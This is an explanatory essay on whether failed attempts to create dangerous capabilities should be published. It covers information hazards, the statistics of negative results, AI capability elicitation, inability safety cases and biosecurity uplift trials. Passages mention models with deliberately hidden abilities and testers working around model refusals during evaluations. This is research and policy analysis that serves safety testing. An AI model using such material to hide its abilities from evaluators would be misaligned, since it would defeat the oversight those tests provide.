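# Whether failed attempts at dangerous capabilities should be published

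## Kinds of failed attempt and degrees of publication

Researchers in biology, computer security and artificial intelligence sometimes deliberately try to produce something that could do great harm. A virologist might try to make a pathogen more contagious, a security team might try to break into the software that runs a power grid, or a company might try to get its own AI model to plan an attack. The stated aim is usually defensive, to find out whether an enemy could do the same. Some of these attempts fail, and researchers abandon others. There is disagreement about what, if anything, they should then publish.

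A record of failed attempts can help attackers as well as defenders. Suppose a laboratory spends two years on five ways of making a virus spread faster, and none of them works. A health agency that reads the account may decide to focus on other threats. Someone who wants the faster virus can skip those five approaches and start with a sixth. Honest researchers benefit from negative results in the same way. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, staff at the institute, a government body that tests AI models, report negative results to one another along with positive ones so that nobody duplicates effort.

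A dangerous capability is an ability of a pathogen, a tool or an AI model that someone could use to cause large-scale harm. For AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, as well as psychological manipulation, AI research and the ability to act autonomously. In a failed attempt, someone deliberately tries to produce or demonstrate such a capability but does not succeed, or gives up first. This definition excludes accidents. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes an Australian group that was looking for a way to control mouse populations when it made a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The group published the work in 2001.

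Tests of AI models fit the definition a little awkwardly, because a company that tries and fails to bring out a dangerous ability in its model has made a failed attempt but will count the result as good news. Testers call this work elicitation, which usually means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses the term more loosely, to mean bringing out abilities to the level that matters for the purpose of the test. For dangerous capabilities that level is normally the most the model can do, and good elicitation can bring a result much closer to it. The AI Security Institute estimates that the gain can match that from using five to twenty times as much computing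 power in training.

### Four causes of failure

An attempt can fail for four reasons. Asking what would have to change for the next try to succeed is a practical way to tell them apart. The examples below are invented.

An attempt may fail because the task is impossible. For example, an engineer might spend a month trying to open a dam's floodgates over the internet, then learn that staff work the gates with a hand crank and that the gates aren't connected to any network. Nobody else could open them remotely either. But this applies only to that dam, and only until its operator motorizes the gates and connects them to a network.

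An attempt can also fail because the method was wrong. A laboratory might spend a year trying to make an animal virus spread through the air with one technique and fail, when another technique that nobody in the group considered would have worked. The next team needs a new idea, but it may not need more money or skill than the first team had.

Some attempts fail because a needed input is missing. It may be a material, a piece of equipment or a skill, including what Lewis and colleagues call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire in the lab and seldom manage to write down. In AI, the missing input can be the model itself. For example, a small company might ask a model to carry out a complete break-in on a practice network, and the model gets through the early stages but then loses track of what it has done. A year later, the company repeats the test with a newer model and the same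 instructions, and the break-in succeeds, which shows that the company's method was sound the first time.

Finally, the effort may have been too weak. A tester might ask a model fifty questions in one afternoon, once each and without tools, and record a score near zero, when the same model would have passed with a month of work and a better set-up. AI researchers have written more about this cause than about the others. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test set-up unless it describes the elicitation used. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on certain multi-step tasks. *The Elicitation Game*, which compares elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes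 that people have sometimes drawn unsuspected abilities out of a model long after its release.

Two other outcomes are often wrongly classed as failures. In one, the attempt worked but its makers dropped it as inefficient. For example, a team shows that its program can recover the passwords of a test system, finds that each password takes four months of computing, and closes the project. The team may record this as a failure, but the capability exists and becomes more practical as computing gets cheaper. When judging biological information, Lewis and colleagues advise considering how hazardous it will become if a technique it depends on is about to get much cheaper.

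The other kind of failed attempt is inconclusive. For example, if a freezer breaks down over a weekend and spoils the samples before anyone can examine them, the experiment has no result. Similar failures in AI are less visible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a faulty configuration can leave testers with a degraded version of a model, and that they may not notice this from the overall scores.

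All of these can look alike to outsiders. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model, poor elicitation, or safeguards that the testers did not try hard enough to get past. A model may refuse a question it could answer, so a refusal that the testers never tried to get around is best classed as weak effort. The people who made the attempt may not know why it failed either. How far their failure is evidence that the task is impossible is a separate problem.

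### Degrees and audiences

Discussions of risky research tend to treat publication as a yes-or-no choice. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, objected that this polarises the debate, and broke the decision into what researchers release, when, and to whom. Their options for content run from a finished program down to a bare idea for misuse. A failed attempt usually leaves no finished product, so a shorter scale will do. The company with the practice network could publish any of the following, and each step normally includes those before it:

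- That it made an attempt: it tried to get a model to break into a network unaided.
- The outcome: the model did not manage it.
- The general method: the model had a standard set of tools and ten tries at each network.
- The full record: every setting and transcript, with the point at which each try broke down.
- The reusable materials: the practice networks, the software built around the model, and any specially trained version of it. In biology these would be strains and samples, and in computer security unfinished attack code.

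Publication rarely reveals why an attempt failed before the third step, and often not before the fourth. A reader who knows only that an attempt failed cannot tell whether the task was impossible or the testers made little effort. The first two steps are therefore of little use to defenders, but the details that would explain the failure would also show the next person where to resume. Testers have reason to keep those details even if they don't publish them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final configuration.

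Researchers can give different amounts of detail to the public, vetted experts and government, or withhold details from everyone. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that AI developers leave sensitive details out of a public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. At every restricted level, researchers would log publicly that they are withholding something. Navaie also wants failures and null results reported alongside successes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes public, trusted-network and private tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). Biology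 has similar schemes. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at the research institute RAND, would let some high-risk projects continue if the researchers limit what they publish about their methods or data.

Release to any audience can also be timed. Ovadya and Whittlestone list release on a fixed date, after periodic review, or when triggered by an outside event, such as someone else publishing the same thing. Nobody knows how many results are never shared. According to Lewis and colleagues, stories circulated during the mousepox debate of researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly hazardous result and had published nothing.

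### Information hazards and attention hazards

Writers on both biology and AI take their vocabulary for the risks of publication from one philosophy paper, Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes several forms. A data hazard can come from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard can come from a general idea without any detail, since a capable developer may work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to a potent idea, which raises the risk even if the idea is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and faces a "vast search task" in finding the best one, so anyone who singles out a few promising ways shortens the search.

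Data hazards come mainly from publishing the full record and the materials. An attention hazard can arise at the first step of publication, when the world learns that a competent group thought something worth trying. A success would reveal more because, unlike a failure, it proves that the thing is possible. Bostrom notes that such a demonstration alone, as with the nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try to repeat it and to succeed.

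Some historical evidence suggests that drawing attention to a type of weapon can lead others to pursue it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda emailed an associate that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were simple to produce. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) use the email as a warning to newcomers in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan built biological weapons after Western powers publicly renounced them in the Geneva protocols, because it concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful. These cases involved official alarm or diplomacy rather than failed experiments, so they are weak evidence about what a report of failure would do.

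Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that public concern about a misuse may be what gets companies to build defences against it, so staying silent to avoid attention hazards can leave other hazards in place. Labelling something an "information hazard" does not settle whether to publish it, because Bostrom deliberately did not weigh such harms against the benefits of information.

Researchers who report a failed attempt often claim both that they tried something that did not work and that it cannot be done. The first claim is normally true, and may help an attacker. If the second is false, the harm comes from defenders who believe it and relax. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is limited to true information, and he expressly left harm from false information out of the paper, so the concept covers only the first of these harms.

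### The three fields

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), on whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders, encourages AI researchers to collect more analogies and concepts before designing disclosure norms. These analogies usually come from biology and computer security. Ovadya and Whittlestone draw on both fields, but caution that the existence of a rule in a field doesn't mean people there widely follow it or benefit from it.

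Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties, and the ones at issue could make a pathogen more dangerous. University and government laboratories do much of this work and publish it in scientific journals. Their incentives favour openness, since funders increasingly require public data and, as Lewis and colleagues remark, few people get tenure for papers they chose not to publish. Journal publishers began to cooperate on handling risky manuscripts in 2003, and the US government set up an advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The best-known dispute was about successful experiments in the early 2010s, which found genetic changes that could let a dangerous bird flu spread through the air between mammals. According to the National Academies, the dispute was over whether publication would give a blueprint to people who wanted a weapon.

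In computer security, the people who publish include independent researchers, security companies and the makers of the software. They mainly practice coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public later, usually by a deadline. A computer emergency response team often helps by passing the information along. This works because the maker can usually repair the flaw. Bakerlee and Alexanian stress that repairing a specific weakness in a biological system is often vastly harder, which limits how far biologists can copy the practice. Coordinated disclosure also applies only when someone finds a flaw, so it doesn't cover a researcher who searches a program for months and finds nothing.

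AI research has a strong habit of openness, though it is less open than its reputation suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observe that few laboratories always publish a system that others can run. Reports of the research can also be incomplete. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave acceptably, Navaie found that only one met the standard for complete reporting, though the sample was tiny and one person did all the coding. The main publishers of results on dangerous capabilities are the companies that build the models and government AI institutes. They publish these results in model reports or system cards, and McCaslin and colleagues find little consistency in how much these disclose about the tests. Developers have a clear motive to publish failed attempts, because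 a company whose testers could not get a model to help with a weapon can offer that as a reason to consider the model safe, an argument known as an inability claim.

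## What a failed attempt proves

An inability claim generalizes from what one group of testers could not do to what anybody could do. This inference is sound only if the testers made enough attempts, tried about as hard and as skilfully as a serious attacker would, and used a test that resembled the real task. If any of these conditions is not met, the failed attempt may be a false negative, meaning a failure at something that was possible all along. In 2014, for example, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare failed to extract a server's secret key through the Heartbleed bug, but outsiders did it within a day.

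*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a successful test sets a lower bound on a system's abilities, because a system that has completed a task can do at least that much. A failed test does not set an upper bound, because people outside the laboratory may get much more out of the same system.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out the full argument that a model is unable to add to the danger of computer attacks. The developer first lists the ways a model could add to the danger, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The developer then concentrates on the easiest, because a model that cannot manage those will very likely fail at harder ones. For each of these, the developer picks a safe substitute, such as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice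 system to find a hidden piece of text. Finally, the developer must show that the model fails the exercise and that the testers drew out its full ability. A critic can object to any of these steps without disputing the test scores. The institute thinks the argument works for systems of low ability, but says that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the level at which a system would count as unsafe. *Safety Cases* (2024) similarly recommends a large margin, because somebody may later build software around a model that makes it more capable than it was in the test.

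### No successes in n trials

Suppose that testers make n independent tries, each with the same unknown chance p of success. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is a special case of a formula that *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) credits to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. With 50 failed trials the bound is about 5.8%, and with 300 it is 1%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

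An attacker may get more than one try. If each try has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The table shows how an attacker with 100 tries would fare if the true rate were as high as the testers' results allow.

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on success per try | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
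|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

If the attacker has as many tries as the testers had, the figure in the last column is always 95%. To bring it down to 5%, testers need about 58 tries for every one they expect the attacker to make. These figures are worst cases, and the true rate may be zero. An attacker who needs three weeks and a stocked laboratory for each try is unlikely to make a hundred. But tries against an AI model can cost pennies, and a script can run them overnight.

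*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines instead how far a run of failures should change someone's mind. Red-teamers play the attacker, here by sending a model prompts meant to draw out something harmful. Suppose the model does harm on either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. Halving the rate of harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. After 520 prompts without any harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall only to 0.77 times their starting value. A reader who thought the higher rate was 50% likely would now think it about 44% likely. Making the odds twenty times smaller would take about 6,000 prompts without any harm. The rarer the harm, the less a fixed number of failures can establish, which is a problem because the worst harms are often expected to be rare.

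*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns this reasoning into a formal test. Testers start by assuming that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate p₀, whereas most experiments start by assuming that there is no effect. They may conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if a model that met the threshold would be unlikely to succeed so few times in n trials. With a threshold of 1%, the usual 5% standard and no successes, they need 299 trials, so 200 failures in a row would not be enough.

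In 299 trials, a model whose true success rate is 0.1%, well under the threshold, still has about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once. After a single success, testers could no longer claim that the rate is below the threshold. The test's power, meaning its chance of supporting that claim when it is true, is therefore only about 74% for such a model. Testers can raise the power by running more trials and allowing for one or two successes.

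Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, based on a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. Testers keep a running score and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Each failure adds a little to the score in favour of absence, and each success subtracts much more. If testers are comparing a rate of 1% with one of 0.1%, a single success cancels out about 254 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that when the capability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. That could save considerable work when each trial is a long attempt to break into a network.

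A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative results were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. These evaluations may still have reached the right answer, but readers have taken them as evidence for a stronger claim than the number of trials supports.

### The elicitation gap

This arithmetic applies only to the set-up that the testers used. If they send a model the same badly worded request 5,000 times, they will learn precisely how it responds to that request, but a reworded one may work on the first try. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded effort could. No formula bounds it, because testers can't count the set-ups they haven't thought of.

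Small shortcomings in a test can add up to a large gap between what a model does and what it could do. A tester might use a cheaper version of the model, turn off its extended reasoning, give it no tools and supply only basic software for working through long tasks. *Frontier Lag* calculates that if nine such choices each preserve 95% of what the model could do, and their effects multiply, 63% remains. If each preserves 90%, 39% remains. This assumes that the choices act independently, but in practice a good choice in one place can make up for a poor one elsewhere. The paper also uses published coding scores to work through an example in which about 12% remains, but several of its steps change the model as well as the set-up, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap for any one model.

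*Frontier Lag* is mainly an audit of how academic papers test AI. In the September 2026 version, Gringras and Salahshoor searched the bibliographic database OpenAlex for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 evaluated such models and met the inclusion criteria. They looked up the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many measures of ability and gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. They then compared the models in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test.

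Across the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score this way, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing, so they had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scorable model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of that. Papers that report their dates may be more careful, or the estimated dates may overstate the gap for the others. There is a gap under either explanation, but its size is uncertain.

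A separate problem is that many abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general when the experiment covered only particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% do this (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be reading about a cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

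The audit has limits as evidence about dangerous capabilities. It covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and counts papers in which AI did well along with those in which it did badly. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they do not know how many results would have changed with a stronger model. But an old result is much more of a problem when it is negative. Later models can usually pass a test that a weak model passed in 2023, but a weak model's failure in 2023 is a poor guide to what later models can do.

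### Studies of uplift

Testing a model by itself also leaves out the person who would use it. An uplift study compares how well people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without an AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, so 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold gain. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. It also calls for a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether its users add anything.

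Two early studies, now mainly of historical interest, show why a result of "no significant effect" can be hard to interpret. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with access to GPT-4 and others with only the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A RAND study published the same month had small teams plan a biological attack and also found no significant difference. RAND's participants used public versions of the models and ran into refusals, while OpenAI supplied a research version with fewer restrictions. When a model keeps refusing requests, a null result partly reflects its safeguards.

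Small samples remained common. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the published work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found samples that were too small, missing control groups, and methods too different to compare.

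They argue that uplift research should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers should decide on the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold gain, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A result that is not significant may mean that there is no effect or only that the study was too small to detect one. Researchers who get such a result should therefore run an equivalence test before saying anything about safety. They name the largest effect they would tolerate and check whether the data rule out anything bigger.

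This reversal also changes how researchers should handle multiple tests. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence for each test so that chance findings don't accumulate. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it can hide real risks, yet Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include it among their tools. The two positions are compatible because the burden of proof differs. Researchers in an uplift study normally have to prove that a danger exists, so a stricter standard makes danger easier to miss. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, the developer has to prove that a danger is absent, which a stricter standard makes harder. With a 1% threshold and ten capabilities to rule out, the developer needs 528 trials without a success for each capability, instead of 299.

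A larger sample doesn't change the fact that the study tests a stand-in for the dangerous task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example: testers can't observe whether an amateur with AI would build a biological weapon, so they can instead test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first show that results on one safe task predict at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar safe tasks. That would be an improvement, but researchers would still have to judge whether the results carry over to the dangerous task.

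### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Most of the team work at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. Earlier hands-on studies were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on this trial for its account of laboratory work.

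The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. From late June to late August 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of the three core tasks as its main measure.

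Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half. The interval excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example, at least for these people, tasks and models.

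The trial was poor at detecting smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. By a standard formula, the trial would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate itself.

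The team planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, at which 75 people in each group would have been enough. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Their forecasts came to 12% without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at about 13% and contradicts the 27% forecast quite firmly. According to a co-author writing for METR (2026), several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result, which seems reasonable for anyone who had shared the forecast. The result does not show that the models gave no help.

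Several secondary results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes the findings as a positive trend without statistical significance.

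The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have solved the problem. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question.

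*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks from a task that begins with choosing materials at the computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which seemed to show that beginners lacked practical skill. But many had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate among those who chose correctly from 21% to 41%. Nobody can tell how the others would have done with better advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had made several consequential mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make, so part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill was a weakness of the models.

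A trial done entirely at a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy on questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's larger figure, a 4.16-fold gain, is an odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. On one test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 27.7% and those without it 5.1%. Models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all they could from the models. These results do not overturn the laboratory trial, because written answers are easier to produce than living cultures, but a null result in the laboratory clearly does not carry over to planning and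 design.

The laboratory trial also did not fully reproduce the conditions of an attack. It supplied a working laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, which made success easier than it would be for a beginner starting from nothing. But a real group might have trained biologists, more than eight weeks and its own purpose-built software, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The models also changed quickly. METR's author counts four major releases during the trial and proposes running such trials about twice a year, though this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

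## Whether a published failure helps the next attacker

A failed attempt can be poor evidence that something is impossible and still help the next person who tries. According to the roadmap argument, an account of the failure shows an attacker which approaches to skip. This is a reason against publishing only if someone is able and willing to continue the work, the account contains something they don't know, it saves them real effort, and the harm from that saving outweighs what everyone else gains from reading the same account.

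People who could build on a published failure may be rare. They have to want the dangerous result and have the skill to pursue the remaining approaches, but not have already found the dead ends themselves. A large state weapons programme may not need the account, and a lone amateur may be unable to use it. But some groups fall in between, such as Iraq's nuclear scientists in the 1980s, who had plenty of money but little experience. A publication also stays available for decades, so someone who can't use it now may be able to when tools improve.

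Even a capable reader may learn nothing from a published failure. Specialists hear from colleagues what other groups have tried, so a bare announcement tells them little, and a suspicious reader may not believe it. The argument that publication adds little is weakest for outsiders, who don't hear this news and have the most to learn from a written record.

A published failure saves an attacker only the time and resources they would have used trying the same approach. That saving is large if each approach takes a year in the laboratory, but close to nothing if it only involves prompting an AI model. Choosing an approach may also be a small part of the work, since a group that knows exactly what to do can still lack the material, money or skill to do it.

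A published failure saves honest researchers the same effort it saves attackers, and there are far more honest researchers. Defenders can also stop guarding against approaches that don't work. But the larger number of researchers doesn't settle whether publishing does more good than harm, because the harm from one successful attack could outweigh the benefit of many years of saved research. An attacker also needs only one working approach, while defenders have to guard against all that remain.

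### A search among ten routes

Bostrom's remark that an adversary faces a vast search task suggests a way to estimate how much time a list of dead ends saves. Suppose there are ten possible routes to a dangerous capability, exactly one works, nobody knows which, and each takes a year to test. An attacker who tries them in random order is equally likely to succeed in any year from the first to the tenth, so the search takes 5.5 years on average.

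Now suppose a laboratory publishes reliable evidence that three of the routes are dead ends. Seven remain, and the attacker's average search falls from 5.5 years to 4, or by about 27%.

If the laboratory was wrong and the working route was among the three, an attacker who believes the report will spend seven years on the other routes before trying those three. Finding the working route then takes two more years on average, for a total of nine. In this case, publication delays the attacker by three and a half years.

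The attacker can allow for the chance that the laboratory was wrong. Suppose the laboratory's tests miss a working route half the time. Before the tests, there was a 70% chance that the working route was outside the three, in which case all three tests would fail, and a 15% chance that it was among the three and the test would miss it. Given that all three tests failed, the chance that the working route is among them is 15/85, or about 18%. The search averages 4 years if the working route is outside the three and 9 years if it is among them, so the overall average is 0.82 × 4 + 0.18 × 9, or about 4.9 years. The expected saving therefore falls from 1.5 years to about 0.6.

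| How often the published tests miss a working route | Chance that it is among the three rejected | Average search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 4.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 20% of the time | 8% | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% of the time | 18% | 4.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 80% of the time | 26% | 5.3 years | 0.2 years |
| Always | 30% | 5.5 years | none |

On average, knowing about the published failures never lengthens an attacker's search, because a route that has failed even a poor test is slightly less likely to work than an untested one. But this assumes the attacker will return to the failed routes if the others don't work. If the tests miss a working route half the time, an attacker who permanently rules out the three failed routes has an 18% chance of never finding the one that works.

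Many negative results come from small samples and weak elicitation, which makes them poor evidence of safety and also a poor guide for attackers to which routes work. But if a skilled reader can see from the full record that the test was weak, that reader may repeat one of the rejected routes properly, perhaps when nobody else would.

How much a published failure saves an attacker depends heavily on several of the assumptions. If the attacker would have started with the same three routes as the laboratory, because every expert in the field considers them the most promising, a reliable report saves the full three years. An attacker rich enough to test all ten routes at once saves the cost of three teams but no time.

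There may also be no route that works. If the chance that one works was initially 50%, three reliable reports of failure lower it to 41%, which might persuade a cautious attacker to give up. However, the chance of success in the first year of searching rises from 5% to 5.9%, because the attacker no longer wastes any of that year on the three dead ends. Such reports can therefore make a project look worse as a whole but better to someone who intends to try only once.

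### What companies will do to hide a dead end

Companies act as if knowledge of dead ends were valuable. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) presents a mathematical model of two firms racing for the same discovery. Both start on a line of research that may be a dead end, and either can switch to a safer line that pays less. Each firm can see its rival's successes, for example through patents, but not its failures or changes of direction. A firm that reaches a dead end therefore switches to the safer line without telling its rival, which keeps paying for research that can't succeed.

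Using figures from the American drug industry, Akcigit and Liu calculate that the two firms together spend 14.9 years of work on the risky line for each successful drug. If they shared their dead ends, they would spend 11 years, and the cost per drug would fall from $499 million to $382 million. Repetition accounts for only part of the difference. The weaker firm also loses confidence after 36 months without news and abandons the risky line, even though that line may be sound.

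A firm in the model hides its dead ends to keep its rival away from the safer line of research, even if that line would bring a profit of only one dollar. This secrecy destroys about 12% of the total value that the two firms could have created by sharing.

These figures come from a calibrated example rather than from observing firms, so they show only how large the effect could be. The model also assumes that either firm could finish the job alone and that both know exactly what they are looking for. A published failure would be worth much less to a group that could not have completed any of the routes.

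Akcigit and Liu treat repeated work as waste because a new drug does good. When the discovery is a weapon, defenders, like the secretive firm in their model, gain from every year an attacker spends on a dead end. But defenders lose if honest laboratories waste years on the same dead end while looking for a vaccine.

American law has come to treat knowledge of what doesn't work, which lawyers call negative know-how, as property. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) explains that an influential 1939 summary of the law limited trade secrets to information in active use, which ruled out failures. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985, originally 1979), a model law for the states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, dropped that condition. Its official comment gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, which "could be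 of great value to a competitor".

Under the Act, a court order against someone who has taken a secret should also last only as long as it takes to cancel their "lead time", the head start they gained over honest competitors. We can think about the harm from a leak in the same way. An attacker who reads about a dead end gains time, but that time doesn't help if the remaining work is beyond them.

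Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, gives the usual justification for protecting failures, which is that an engineer who has tried several bad ways of making a product could describe them to a new employer, and that rival should then find the good way sooner. Ferzacca thinks the protection does more harm than good, partly because it can seem to oblige engineers to repeat their old mistakes to avoid "using" what they learned, and would rather have competitors share their failures under contract. Both sides assume that dead ends are useful to know about, which is decent evidence that people in industry value this knowledge. But the Act protects information with potential as well as actual value, so its existence does not prove that a typical failure is worth much.

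### Iraq's calutrons

The roadmap argument is hard to test against history because people who have benefited from someone else's failed weapons research seldom explain how. One possible test case is Iraq's attempt in the 1980s to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that use electromagnetism to separate out the uranium needed for a bomb. American scientists invented calutrons during the Manhattan Project, but later bomb-makers preferred other methods. By 1991, according to *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, the scientific literature described calutrons more completely than any other enrichment method. A 1958 book explained which parts had given the American scientists the most trouble and how to solve those problems.

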